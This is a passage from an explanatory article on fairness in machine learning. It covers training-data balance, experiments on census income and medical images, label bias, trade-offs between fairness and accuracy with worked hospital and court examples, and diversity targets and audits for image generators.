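A small group can have lower error than a large one. In a model that predicted deaths in intensive care from the notes of 25,879 patients, Hispanic patients had the lowest error, although they made up 3.4% of patients and white patients made up 70.8%. Error rates for cancer patients ranged from 12% to 30% between ethnic groups, so a developer might start by collecting more information about cancer patients. For predictions of book ratings, estimates suggested that sampling more books by authors of the less represented gender could eliminate the gap in accuracy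 between genders.

Only variance is easy to measure. A developer can retrain the model on random samples and see how often its predictions change. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) explains that noise and bias are defined by comparison with the best possible classifier, which is rarely available. A developer can still plot each group's error as the training set grows. If a group's curve has flattened, more records of the same kind are unlikely to help. Errors for poorly served groups may come mostly from noise or bias, which would be consistent with the 2025 finding that these groups often gain nothing from a larger share of the data.

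### The census experiment

Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard compared reflection with coverage by predicting incomes from the 2018 American Community Survey. The data described 195,665 Californians, with nine facts about each, including age, education, weekly hours, sex and race. In each of five rounds, they set aside a fifth of the people for testing and drew samples of 31,306 people from the rest.

The proportional sample matched California's mix across 54 combinations of age band, sex and race. Of the two coverage samples, the density-based one favoured people who were unlike their nearest neighbours in the data, and the geometric one favoured sets of people with high geometric diversity. Both included far more people from small racial groups than the proportional sample did. The effective number of races was 3.3 in the proportional sample, 6.2 in the density-based one and 7.0 in the geometric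 one.

| Training data | Prediction error | Disparity in predictions | Departure from equalised odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 156,532 people | 0.7912 | 0.229 | 0.0016 |
| Proportional | 0.7915 | 0.240 | 0.0017 |
| Density-based coverage | 0.8321 | 0.164 | 0.0010 |
| Geometric coverage | 0.7989 | 0.214 | 0.0015 |

The error is the mean squared difference between the logarithms of predicted and actual income. The disparity measures how much the distribution of predicted incomes differs between White and Native American people. A disparity of 0.24 means that the share of people predicted to earn less than a given amount differs between the two groups by up to 24 percentage points.

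The proportional sample did almost as well as the full data while using a fifth as many people. Density-based coverage cut the disparity by about a third and raised the error by 5%. That increase is small in practice, because the typical prediction went from being wrong by a factor of about 2.4 to a factor of about 2.5. Geometric coverage was a compromise that cut the disparity by 11% and raised the error by 1%.

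The ranking changed outside California, where the density-based model had a lower error than the proportional one in 41 of 50 places (the other 49 states and Puerto Rico). Its error was 4% lower on average across all 50. When the task was only to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000, it did better in 43. Proportional sampling also did better in Massachusetts and worse elsewhere when the models were trained on Massachusetts data. These results favour reflection when a developer knows exactly where a system will be used, but coverage is safer if the system may also be used elsewhere.

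The published comparison gives no separate error for Native Americans, who were 0.9% of the Californians, so the experiment does not show that coverage made predictions more accurate for them. A smaller disparity could partly mean that the model understated a real difference in income. The density-based sample also differed from the population in other ways, including hours worked, so race alone may not explain the results. The models were linear, and a straight line fitted to a curved relationship has to be wrong somewhere. The mix of data determines where, so a more flexible model might be less sensitive to the mix.

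In a more recent test of large pretrained models, performance on US data was also a poor guide to performance in Brazil. With a classifier trained on US data, RayDINO reached an area under the curve of 0.783 on Brazilian chest X-rays, compared with 0.758 for the next best model, even though it was not the best on the US data. The test did not compare proportional and coverage samples.

### Sex balance in medical images

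In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis* (2020), Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues trained models to detect 14 conditions in chest X-rays. They varied the share of women in the training data from 0% to 100% in steps of 25 percentage points, while keeping the number of images and the number of cases of each disease the same. They repeated the experiment on 20 random splits.

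Models trained on X-rays from one sex did consistently worse on the other. Even when a sex supplied 25% of the images, average performance on its patients was significantly lower than with a balanced set. A model trained on equal numbers of women and men did about as well on each sex as a model trained only on that sex. The results held for three types of neural network and two large collections of X-rays.

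However, equal numbers do not guarantee equal accuracy. In *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias* (2023), Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues repeated the work on the same two collections, using one image per patient so that people with dozens of scans would not dominate. For a collapsed lung, models did better on men in one collection with every training mix, even one containing only women. In the other collection, the trend reversed.

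One theory was that the gap arose because breast tissue obscures the lungs, but the gap remained when Weng and colleagues cropped out the lower two fifths of every image. They also trained models on each collection and tested them on the other. A large gap appeared only in tests on the first collection, regardless of where the training images came from. This suggests a problem with the test images or their labels, which rebalancing the training data can't correct. The researchers found signs that many X-rays labelled as healthy were mislabelled.

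Albiero, Zhang and Bowyer (2020), in *How Does Gender Balance In Training Data Affect Face Recognition Accuracy?*, trained 42 face recognition models on seven ratios of men to women. Accuracy was usually higher for men, and the gap was smallest when the training data contained more men than women. That mix did not give the highest accuracy for women, for men or on average, so a requirement to minimise the gap would have made the system less accurate than it could have been.

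Two papers from 2026 found that the balance of sexes in training data affects accuracy, but in different ways. In *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, models did better on men when men were the majority of the training data, but the basic model did about equally well on both sexes when the data were balanced or mostly female. *The influence of sample size and covariate distributions on neuroanatomical normative modeling* reports that models of brain anatomy tended to have lower errors for whichever sex was over-represented, and that the difference grew with the imbalance.

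RayDINO's developers repeated Larrazabal and colleagues' test on large pretrained models. They left each model unchanged and trained only a small classifier on top of it, using images from one sex. RayDINO had a significant gap in all four comparisons, while two rival models had significant gaps in three and two of them, respectively. But RayDINO was so much more accurate overall that, on average, it did better on men with a classifier trained on women than the best rival did with one trained on men, and the same was true with the sexes reversed. A buyer who compared only the gaps would have chosen a model that was less accurate for both sexes. The pretraining data included both sexes, so the test does not show what would happen if that data had left one out.

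### Better data or better engineers

Developers could instead try to change how engineers work. In *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) compared several options in the field experiment that Fazelpour and De-Arteaga discuss. About 400 engineers, most in a machine learning course and the rest freelancers, wrote programs to predict adults' mathematics scores from facts on a job application. Each program then predicted scores for 20,000 new people, for a total of about 8.2 million predictions.

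The researchers randomly assigned the engineers to four groups. One received representative training data. The other three received what *Biased Programmers?* calls a "dataset of convenience", which over-represented people who fitted common expectations about who is good at mathematics. Of these three, one got no help, one got a reminder that algorithms can be biased, and one got the reminder and a short, plain guide to correcting for unrepresentative samples. The test included pairs of applicants who were identical except for gender, so the researchers could directly measure gender's effect on the predictions.

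Representative data reduced bias the most. About a third of the benefit came from engineers with representative data working longer and responding more to incentives. An estimate that holds engineers' effort fixed would therefore understate the value of representative data.

The reminder made predictions more accurate, mainly by reducing variance rather than bias. Engineers who understood the technical guide did reduce bias, but most did not follow it, and their programs turned out worse than those of engineers who had only been reminded. A company that relies on written guidance should therefore check whether its engineers have applied it correctly.

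The women's programs were no less biased than the men's, but the errors of two men's programs were more alike than those of a man's and a woman's. Averaging two predictions halves their random variation if their errors are unrelated, but changes nothing if they err in the same way. Combining programs across genders therefore improved accuracy. This supports diverse teams as a way to improve performance, but only where a team combines independent predictions. The researchers calculated the benefit by pairing programs afterwards and did not observe mixed teams at work. Magalhães and colleagues' 2026 experiment did use real pairs, but the pairs ranked user stories rather than building models.

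### When the data record the wrong thing

Changing the mix of data won't help if the model is trained to predict the wrong outcome. Obermeyer and colleagues showed this in 2019 with a healthcare algorithm that predicted future cost as a stand-in for medical need. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* recounts that hospitals using its scores to choose patients for extra care were less likely to choose Black patients than equally sick white ones.

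Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one's care will cost $10,000 next year and the other's $7,000 because the second patient lives far from a clinic. A model that ranks patients' health by predicted cost would rank the second patient as healthier. Training it on a million more records would make its cost predictions more precise without correcting the ranking. Adding each patient's distance to a clinic might make this worse, since it would help the model predict who will go without treatment.

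Testing by group would not have exposed the problem either. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* notes that the algorithm predicted costs equally well for Black and white patients. Splitting error into bias, variance and noise would also miss the problem, because this method measures all three against the recorded outcome. Chen and colleagues explicitly exclude historical bias in the labels from their analysis.

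The remedy was to have the algorithm predict a more direct measure of illness. *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* reports that correcting the disparity would have raised the percentage of Black patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* stresses that these numbers come from one algorithm at one academic medical centre. Other hospitals might see a smaller or larger change. The same problem could arise wherever access to care is unequal and an algorithm uses spending to measure need.

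Developers can look for such a problem before they collect much data. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* prompts them to check whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. The 2025 work on racial bias in health datasets tested a tool called AEquity, which compares how readily a model learns different outcomes for each group. Its developers applied it to a racially balanced set of 1,024 patients, 3% of the available records, with total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions as the possible targets. They report that this sample was enough to identify the least biased of the three. However, the tool can only compare recorded outcomes, and a count of diagnosed conditions will also miss illness in people who rarely see a doctor.

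Large pretrained models reduce this problem only in the first stage of training. RayDINO learned from images without human labels, so radiologists' mistaken diagnoses could not bias its pretraining. But its developers acknowledge that such bias can still enter during fine-tuning, when the model needs labels to learn a particular task.

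## When fairness across groups costs overall accuracy

Some of the changes to training data described above made a system fairer but less accurate, as the most even-handed sample did in the census experiment. Sometimes this loss of accuracy is unavoidable. In other cases it comes from mistaken labels, an unrepresentative test or a badly built model, and a developer can avoid it.

### The accuracy-fairness frontier

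Suppose a hospital uses a model to decide which patients to send for a lung scan. Of 1,000 patients who have cancer, 800 belong to group A and 200 to group B. There are five models to choose from, none of which would refer more patients than the hospital can scan. The figures are invented.

| | Cancers caught in A | Cancers caught in B | Caught overall | Gap between groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
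| Model 1 | 760 (95%) | 140 (70%) | 900 | 25 points |
| Model 2 | 728 (91%) | 162 (81%) | 890 | 10 points |
| Model 3 | 680 (85%) | 168 (84%) | 848 | 1 point |
| Model 4 | 640 (80%) | 160 (80%) | 800 | 0 points |
| Model 5 | 720 (90%) | 138 (69%) | 858 | 21 points |

Model 5 is a poor choice whatever the hospital values, because model 2 catches more cancers in both groups and has a smaller gap. Among the other four models, a smaller gap always means fewer cancers caught. These four form the accuracy-fairness frontier, the set of models for which no alternative does better on one measure without doing worse on the other. Liang, Lu and Mu (2021) define this idea formally in *Algorithm Design*.

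A hospital whose model is on the frontier faces a trade-off between fairness and accuracy, but a hospital that uses model 5 can catch 32 more cancers and halve the gap by switching to model 2. Models like model 5 may be common. *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* (2026) notes that developers who train a model with a penalty for unfairness often end up below the frontier, where one group could do better without any other group doing worse. Auerbach, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms*, offer a statistical test for whether such an improvement exists. The test could help a US court decide whether a business needs a practice that has a disparate impact.

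Wilms and Heitz (2026) prove in *Fairness vs Performance* that, for yes-or-no decisions, every rule on the frontier between fairness and performance applies a cut-off to each person's probability of success, and that the cut-off can differ between groups. This holds whether the developer adjusts the data, the training or the finished model. Under some definitions of fairness, the best rule selects the people below a cut-off, which would be hard to explain to the stronger candidates it rejects.

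Using different cut-offs for different groups can be legally risky. Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, note that lawyers commonly read US credit law as forbidding separate models for different groups. But Liang and colleagues prove that leaving group membership out of a model can leave every designer worse off, however much weight they give to fairness. Leaving it out also doesn't guarantee a single standard. Wilms and Heitz give an example of a model that isn't given the protected attribute but still ends up with a different cut-off for each group.

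### Where a real cost comes from

A fairness requirement lowers overall accuracy when it rules out decisions that an accurate model would make. This can happen when groups differ in their base rates, the share of each group that has the outcome in question. If one group would repay loans at a higher rate than another, even a lender with perfect foresight would have to make mistakes to approve both groups at the same rate, as demographic parity requires.

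A fairness condition can also rule out the most accurate rule. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) examines this for courts that decide whom to detain before trial. Let p be the probability that a defendant will commit a violent crime if released, and c the cost of detaining someone, measured in crimes prevented. Each detention then has an expected benefit of p − c. The total benefit is highest if the court detains exactly the defendants whose p is above c, with the same cut-off for every race.

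Suppose that, to equalise some measure across racial groups, a court detains white defendants whose risk of violent crime is above 10% and Black defendants whose risk is above 20%. It will detain a white defendant whose risk is 12% and release a Black defendant whose risk is 18%. For every 100 such pairs, the court could prevent six more violent crimes on average by reversing the two decisions, without detaining any more people. Using data from Broward County, Florida, Corbett-Davies and colleagues found that meeting common definitions of fairness could substantially reduce public safety. Their calculation covers only the immediate effects of each decision, not any long-term harm that detention does to defendants or their communities.

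The third source is a fixed budget. If a clinic has 500 appointments, it can offer one more to group B only by taking one from group A. Goethals, Delaney and colleagues (2024), in *Resource-constrained Fairness*, calculate the largest loss these swaps can cause. If a share s of the population loses an appointment to someone else, and a share b needs one, the share of people in need whom the clinic reaches can fall by at most s/b. With two groups, s can't exceed the smaller group's share of the population. If that group is 2% of the population and 25% of people need an appointment, the loss is at most 8 percentage points. It will usually be less, because some of the people who gain an appointment need it too.

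### Costs that disappear on inspection

Biased labels can make a fairer model look less accurate. Suppose 50 of 100 applicants from a group could do a job, but prejudiced recruiters recorded only 40 of them as suitable. A model that picks exactly the right 50 scores 90% against these records, while one that copies the recruiters' decisions scores 100%. The fairer model appears 10 points less accurate, although it made no mistakes. The healthcare algorithm that predicted spending instead of illness had a similar problem.

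The measured effect on overall accuracy also depends on the mix of people in the test set. Suppose a change to a system cuts the error rate in a small group from 30% to 10% but raises it in a large group from 5% to 6.5%. If the large group makes up 95% of the test set, the overall error rate there rises from 6.3% to 6.7%. If the large group makes up only 80% of the system's future users, the error rate across all users falls from 10% to 7.2%.

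A third possibility is poor engineering. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) discusses an earlier analysis of fairness methods for computer vision. None of the methods used held-out data (examples kept back from training) to estimate error rates. Large vision models can fit their training images perfectly, so their errors on those images are a poor guide to their performance on new ones. Most of the methods narrowed the gap between groups by detecting fewer cases in every group. The most likely explanation is that they simply produced worse models.

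If data are scarce, even a careful developer may miss the intended balance between groups' errors. Fallah and colleagues show that estimating a model from limited data can raise one group's error and lower the other's, even when the weighted total hardly changes. They recommend collecting similar numbers of records from each group if the groups differ greatly and the developer doesn't know how their characteristics are distributed. This applies even if the developer cares more about one group's errors.

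### Why three measures cannot all be equal

Some definitions of fairness conflict with each other, whatever happens to accuracy. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows why with one equation. Suppose a test flags some of the N people in a group. A share p of the group has the condition, and the test misses a share m of those people. It therefore flags pN(1 − m) people correctly. If its precision (the share of flags that are correct) is v, there are (1 − v)/v wrong flags for every correct one. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the (1 − p)N people without the condition gives

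false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)

If two groups have the same precision and the same miss rate, the last two factors are equal, so the false positive rates can be equal only if p is the same in both groups. For example, a sample of 1,000 people from each of two groups might have a precision of 0.8 and a miss rate of 0.2 in both.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 20% |
| --- | --- | --- |
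| People with the condition | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| People without the condition | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 0.20 | 0.05 |

An innocent person in the first group is four times as likely to be flagged as one in the second. A developer could instead set the false positive rate at 0.10 in both groups and keep the miss rate at 0.2. The test would then wrongly flag 50 people in the first group and 80 in the second. Its precision would be 89% in the first group and 67% in the second, so a flag would be much weaker evidence against someone from the second group.

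A difference in recorded reoffending rates explains much of the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. In the Broward County data, the rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Even if COMPAS had the same precision and miss rate for both groups, its false positive rate would be about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The actual ratio was nearly 2, partly because COMPAS missed a smaller share of the Black defendants who went on to reoffend.

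The equation shows that when base rates differ between groups, a test can't have equal precision, miss rates and false positive rates across them unless it makes no false positives. It can still equalize any two of the three. The equation has no term for overall accuracy, so it doesn't prove that fairness makes a system less accurate, and a better model could still reduce every kind of error in both groups. The equation also takes the recorded base rates as given. If police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, their arrest practices account for part of the difference in recorded reoffending.

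### Evidence from public services and hospitals

The loss of accuracy varies widely in practice. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, measured it for four programmes that can help only a limited number of people or places.

| Programme | Places on the list | Groups compared | p-value for change in precision |
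| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mental health outreach to people at risk of jail, Kansas | 500 | Race and ethnicity | 0.84 |
| Housing safety inspections, San Jose | 500 | Richer and poorer areas | 0.47 |
| Support for pupils likely to drop out, El Salvador | 10,000 | Pupils old for their year and others | 0.71 |
| Help for school funding appeals, United States | 1,000 | Schools with more and less poverty | 0.83 |

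The first three were real partnerships with governments, and the fourth was a simulation using public data. The researchers trained models on past records, then used the next period's data to choose a cut-off for each group so that the programme would reach the same share of people in need in every group. They tested the cut-offs on a later period. The list stayed the same length throughout, so a more precise list also reached more people in need.

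Before the adjustment, the share reached was at least 50% higher in the better-served group, and the disparity was as large as 250% in El Salvador. The adjustment greatly reduced these gaps and changed precision by no more than 1 percentage point in any programme. That small change is better evidence than the p-values that the adjustment did little harm to precision, because with only 5 to 10 test periods per programme, a statistical test could easily miss a modest loss.

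A simple adjustment was enough. In Kansas, the researchers also tried choosing the best model separately for each group, but this closed less of the gap for Hispanic residents, who were about 11% of the population. A model can look good by chance in a group that small.

Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that the cost would be larger under two conditions. One is a longer list, because people in need become sparser further down and a programme has to add more names to reach each one. The other is a model that predicts much less well for one group. The idea about list length needs more testing, because Goethals and colleagues found that precision sometimes changed sharply when places were scarce. Although the cost was "negligible" for the programme as a whole, some people in the better-served group still lost their places to people in the other group.

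*An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction* (Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah, 2020) reports a much greater loss of accuracy in medicine. It covers 25 combinations of database, outcome and protected attribute, and its largest set of patients, drawn from a database of insurance claims, numbered about 8 million. The researchers trained models to predict outcomes such as death in hospital or readmission within 30 days, and applied increasingly strong penalties for differences between groups. The penalties usually narrowed the difference they targeted, but they made predictions worse within nearly every group. In one case, the strongest penalty widened the difference it was meant to reduce.

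The difference in methods probably explains much of the contrast with the public programmes. Moving a cut-off doesn't change how people are ranked within each group. The medical penalties acted during training and pushed the whole range of predicted risks to match across groups, so the models could lose information that separated sicker patients from healthier ones. A developer who needs equality only in the final decisions should therefore try adjusting cut-offs first.

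### Levelling down

Mittelstadt and colleagues use the term "levelling down" for achieving equality by making the better-served group worse off without helping anyone else. Model 4 in the lung scan example does this. Compared with model 2, it removes the gap but misses 88 more cancers in group A and 2 more in group B.

Developers rarely intend to make one group's results worse, but a parity requirement can lead them to do so. Parity requires only that the two groups' numbers match, and a developer who also wants accuracy will look for the way to match them that loses the least. Changing decisions about borderline people, where the model is least confident, reduces accuracy the least. Because both groups include such people, the developer can preserve the most accuracy by raising one group's results a little and lowering the other's.

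Mittelstadt and colleagues ran standard examples from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, and saw this pattern in both. It would not have shown up in the usual reports, which give only the gap between groups. That gap shrinks the same way whether the worse-off group gains or the better-off group loses.

Making outcomes fairer across groups can also reduce overall performance in deployed systems. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) examined a system that Meta introduced under a legal settlement to distribute ads for opportunities more evenly across groups. The system improved results on the settlement's measures but raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw the ads.

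Taking something from the better-served group isn't always levelling down. If the hospital moves scans from group A to group B, as it does when it switches from model 1 to model 2, some patients in B benefit. Goethals and colleagues argue that a fixed budget often makes such redistribution necessary, and that leaving places unused for the sake of equality would be levelling down.

Levelling down can occasionally be justified as a temporary tactic. Mittelstadt and colleagues describe how Benton County, Oregon, stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone during a dispute over same-sex marriage, putting pressure on the state to extend the right. They contrast this with Jackson, Mississippi, which closed its public swimming pools rather than desegregate them. A developer might similarly withhold a system from everyone until it works for the group it fails, but releasing a cancer test after deliberately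 making it worse for some patients is very different.

### A minimum for every group, or priority to the worst-off

Two kinds of rule avoid levelling down, and they can lead to different choices. One sets a minimum performance for every group, and the other gives priority to the group that does worst.

| The hospital's rule | Its choice | Cancers caught |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Catch the most cancers overall | Model 1 | 900 |
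| Catch at least 80% in every group, then the most overall | Model 2 | 890 |
| Do the best for the worst-off group | Model 3 | 848 |
| Make the gap as small as possible | Model 4 | 800 |

Mittelstadt and colleagues favour minimum levels, and tested them on 1994 census data by requiring a minimum rate of favourable decisions for both sexes. Raising the minimum lifted women's rate until it matched men's, without lowering men's. This usually reduced accuracy more than enforcing ordinary parity did for the same degree of equality, because it meant changing decisions the model had made with more confidence. They show these results on training data, so the rates might be less equal for people outside that data.

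A minimum standard is easy to test, as with the 2% limit on errors at the office door, but someone has to choose a number strict enough to protect people and not so strict that no model can pass. A minimum also permits any gap between groups as long as they all meet it. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) suggests combining equality with a baseline for each group, so that a developer can narrow the gap without pushing any group below the baseline.

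According to *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026), giving more weight to helping the worst-off group never lowers any group's acceptance rate, while giving more weight to equality can lower the advantaged group's. That result assumes each group's cut-off can move independently. A fixed budget prevents this, and Goethals and colleagues prove that doing the best for the worst-off group then leads to equality.

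The allocation also depends on whether "worst-off" refers to a rate or a number, as *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* (2026) shows. Suppose 300 people in one group and 100 in another need help, and there are 100 places. Helping the same share of each group gives 75 places to the first and 25 to the second. Helping as many people as possible in whichever group gets fewer places gives 50 to each.

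The main weakness of strict priority is that it allows any loss to one group for the smallest gain to another. Model 3 catches six more cancers than model 2 in group B but 48 fewer in group A. A milder version might count each cancer caught in group B as two in group A, which would still favor model 2. For most systems, it seems better to start by setting a minimum for every group, then choose the model with the best overall result among those that meet it. This protects the worst-served group without accepting large losses in one group for small gains in another.

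### Should overall accuracy come first?

The best argument for maximising overall accuracy is that a missed cancer is as bad for a patient in group A as for one in group B, and model 1 catches ten more cancers than model 2. A single cut-off also treats people with the same risk alike. On this view, a performance gap between groups isn't unfair in itself. *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (2026) describes the view that such gaps are fair if they come from legitimate differences between groups or from one group's cases being harder to judge.

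One objection to maximising average accuracy is that a group's size has nothing to do with how much its members deserve. A developer who maximises the average also has little reason to find out why the system works badly for a small group. The system may work better for group A only because the developer collected far more data from it, which gives A's patients no special claim to better service. Errors also add up when lenders, employers and clinics all buy systems with the same weakness, because they then all turn away the same people.

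Overall accuracy deserves more weight than fairness across groups when the records are reliable, each error does similar harm and every group already gets acceptable service. The hospital doesn't meet the third condition, because model 1 misses 30% of cancers in group B. Choosing model 2 still means ten more missed cancers, and the hospital should say so openly. It should also seek funding for more scans. Goethals and colleagues observe that adding resources for a disadvantaged group is often politically easier than taking them from others.

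### Writing the trade-off into a specification

Any choice on the frontier implicitly weights one group against the other. Moving from model 1 to model 2 catches 32 fewer cancers in A and 22 more in B, so it makes sense only if each cancer caught in B counts for at least 1.45 in A. Moving from model 2 to model 3 makes sense only if each counts for at least 8. Fallah and colleagues describe such weights for a population that is 90% one group. Giving that group's average error a weight of 0.9 counts every person equally, while a weight of 0.5 counts the two groups equally, so each member of the smaller group counts nine times as much as a member of the larger one.

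The hospital's specification could state the trade-off like this.

| Part | Statement |
| --- | --- |
| Harm | A cancer that the model fails to refer for a scan |
| Minimum | At least 80% of cancers caught in each group |
| Choice among models that pass | The one that catches the most cancers overall within the scan budget |
| Highest price | 15 fewer cancers caught per 1,000 than the best model without the minimum |
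| Rate of exchange | At most 1.5 extra misses in one group for each extra cancer caught in the worse-served group |
| Levelling down | No reduction in one group's rate unless another group gains from it |
| Evidence | Each group's rate before and after the change, from new patients with confirmed diagnoses |
| If no model passes | No launch until the hospital has found more scans or the developer has improved the model |

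Model 2 stays within the limits on lost overall accuracy and on the trade-off between groups, but the 162 of 200 cancers it caught in group B are too few to show that its true detection rate there is above 80%. To be 95% confident, the hospital would need to see about 170 caught, or test the model on many more patients from that group.

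## Diversity requirements on generated images and text

The prompt "a photo of a doctor" has no single correct answer, so a tester can't count a model's mistakes as they can with lung scans, which either show cancer or don't. A picture of a white man and a picture of a Black woman both do what the user asked, but neither can represent doctors by itself. A diversity requirement can therefore apply only to many pictures taken together, and someone first has to choose the mix of people they should show.

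Image models produce some demographic mix even if their developers don't choose one. Balestrio (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, generated 3,200 pictures from four plain prompts, such as "a person, photorealistic", and used software to classify the people in them. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image produced women 94% of the time, while OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 produced men 71% of the time. The software classified about 96% of the people in each model's pictures as white. Results also varied with the wording of the prompt. GPT Image 1.5 produced men in 99% of pictures of "a human being" but only 28% of pictures of "someone", a difference OpenAI is unlikely to have chosen.

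### Choosing a target

Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, built a tool that asks the user for a target and generates pictures to match it. If the user wants real-world shares, a language model looks them up. The table below gives the number of pictures out of 100. The second row is what GPT-4o returned for "doctor", with a confidence score of 0.82, so it is not an official statistic. The third row uses the 2020 US census and counts Hispanic people under "Other".

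| Target | White | Asian | Black | Other |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal shares | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Real doctors | 55 | 20 | 6 | 19 |
| The user's country (US) | 58 | 6 | 12 | 24 |

A model that met the equal target exactly would have to change 30 of every 100 pictures to match real doctors, and one that matched real doctors would have to change 14 to match the US population. The fourth option, following whatever the prompt implies, sets no numerical target for "a photo of a doctor" but a fairly clear one for "a doctor in a village clinic in Nigeria".

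Giving each group an equal share requires no statistics, but the result depends on the choice of categories. Splitting "Asian" into South Asian and East Asian would raise the Asian share from 25% to 40%. Real occupational shares reflect the world as it is, including its history of exclusion, but they can be hard to find. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and Brown, 2026) uses a weighted average of 46% for the share of women among US cleaners, because the share is about 29% for janitors and 89% for housekeeping staff. Matching the demographics of the user's country gives people pictures that look like the society around them, but in the US it would show twice as many Black doctors as there are, hiding a shortage that many people want fixed.

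Nobody has to use one target for every prompt. Jung, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Group Proportional Representation for Text-to-Image Models*, let the reference population change with the request. It might be equal numbers of women and men for "CEO", and the actual players for an athlete at the 2022 men's football World Cup. For simple groups, their score is

gap = the largest |share of pictures − share of reference population| for any group counted

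The groups can be intersectional, so the score also detects when a set of pictures is balanced by sex and by race but includes no Black women.

### Ways to change the pictures

The simplest intervention is to rewrite the prompt before the model receives it. To match the racial makeup of real doctors, Nizam and Davis's tool would send about 55 of 100 requests as "a doctor who is White", 6 as "a doctor who is Black or African American", and so on. A service that makes one picture at a time could choose the wording at random with the same odds.

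Other methods intervene while the model is generating the image. Diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion start from random noise and remove it in steps, and a developer can adjust each step to make the image more likely to show someone from a chosen group. This requires access to the model's internal workings, which customers of a closed system don't have.

Developers can also fine-tune the model. Jung and colleagues used their gap score as a training penalty and report more balanced images than earlier methods produced, with no loss of quality.

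Changing the original training data is the most basic remedy and perhaps the least predictable. In figures from *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (2023), women appear to make up 41% of the training pictures for "doctor", but between 9% and 53% of the pictures the model generated, depending on which of four prompt wordings was used. So balancing the data would not necessarily have balanced the output. A general reason, given in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026), is that generative models tend to over-produce what is already common in their data.

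Nizam and Davis compared several methods on 30 occupations, aiming for equal numbers of people with light, medium and dark skin. Their score adds up the squared differences between actual and target shares, so 0 is perfect and 0.67 means everyone fell into one skin-tone group.

| Method | High-status jobs | Middling jobs | Low-status jobs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No intervention | 0.179 | 0.122 | 0.087 |
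| EntiGen (fixed changes to the prompt) | 0.305 | 0.294 | 0.535 |
| ITI-GEN (prompt terms learned from example pictures) | 0.344 | 0.274 | 0.388 |
| Fair Diffusion (steering) | 0.077 | 0.009 | 0.170 |
| Nizam and Davis's quotas | 0.023 | 0.027 | 0.039 |

Two of the methods made the imbalance worse by overshooting. EntiGen gave dark skin to 78% of people in high-status jobs, when the target was a third. Nizam and Davis attribute this to captions mentioning dark skin more often than light skin, so that requesting dark skin in a prompt has a strong effect and requesting light skin has little. Fair Diffusion did best on mid-status jobs but pushed low-status jobs, which the model already filled with darker-skinned people, further in the same direction. The quotas did best overall, but their inventors ran the comparison and used an older model. They also didn't check whether naming a skin colour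 changed people's clothes, expressions or surroundings, which could replace one stereotype with another.

### Why automatic labels are weak evidence

Scores like these usually come from software that finds each face and assigns it a race, sex or skin tone. Because people in generated pictures have no real identity, these labels can only be judged against how viewers perceive them, and viewers disagree. For *EquiSteer* (2026), a steering method, two people labelled 600 pictures. On race, they disagreed with each other about as often as either disagreed with the best classifier. In *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), twelve people rated how stereotyped pictures were. Their agreement was 0.65 for gender and 0.37 for disability, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

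Classification software can also be biased. *Text-to-Image Representativity Fairness Evaluation Framework* (2024) found that DeepFace, a common classifier, favoured the label "white" in four of six occupations. Balestrio used DeepFace, so the 96% figure may be too high. Balestrio's separate measurements of skin colour add to the doubt. Gemini's images of "a person" had an average tone of about 5 on the ten-point Monk scale, which is surprisingly dark for a set of people who are nearly all white. Balestrio suggests that make-up, especially blush, may partly explain the dark average.

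The strongest evidence in favour of automatic labels comes from *ContextBias* (2026), where software matched the consensus of three people on 83% of answers. But the task was to judge how often features appeared in sets of ten pictures, not to label single faces. Labels for sex seem safer than labels for race. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, one author checked 50 pictures by eye and found that DeepFace had the apparent sex right in 48.

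A head count may also miss what users care about. *BAFIS* (Klassert, Ulges and Fu, 2026) tested five image models and found that standard bias scores only partly matched users' ratings.

### What recent audits found

Gupta and Brown generated 8,000 pictures of people in 20 occupations with four generations of Stable Diffusion. Compared with the US workforce, the models under-represented women by 20 to 31 percentage points on average. Women are 48% of US scientists but were 1% to 18% of the scientists in the pictures. The third generation was the worst, so newer models were not reliably better. A small test of OpenAI's GPT-image-1 on five occupations produced 69% men, compared with 85% for Stable Diffusion. Errors in the labels are very unlikely to explain gaps this large.

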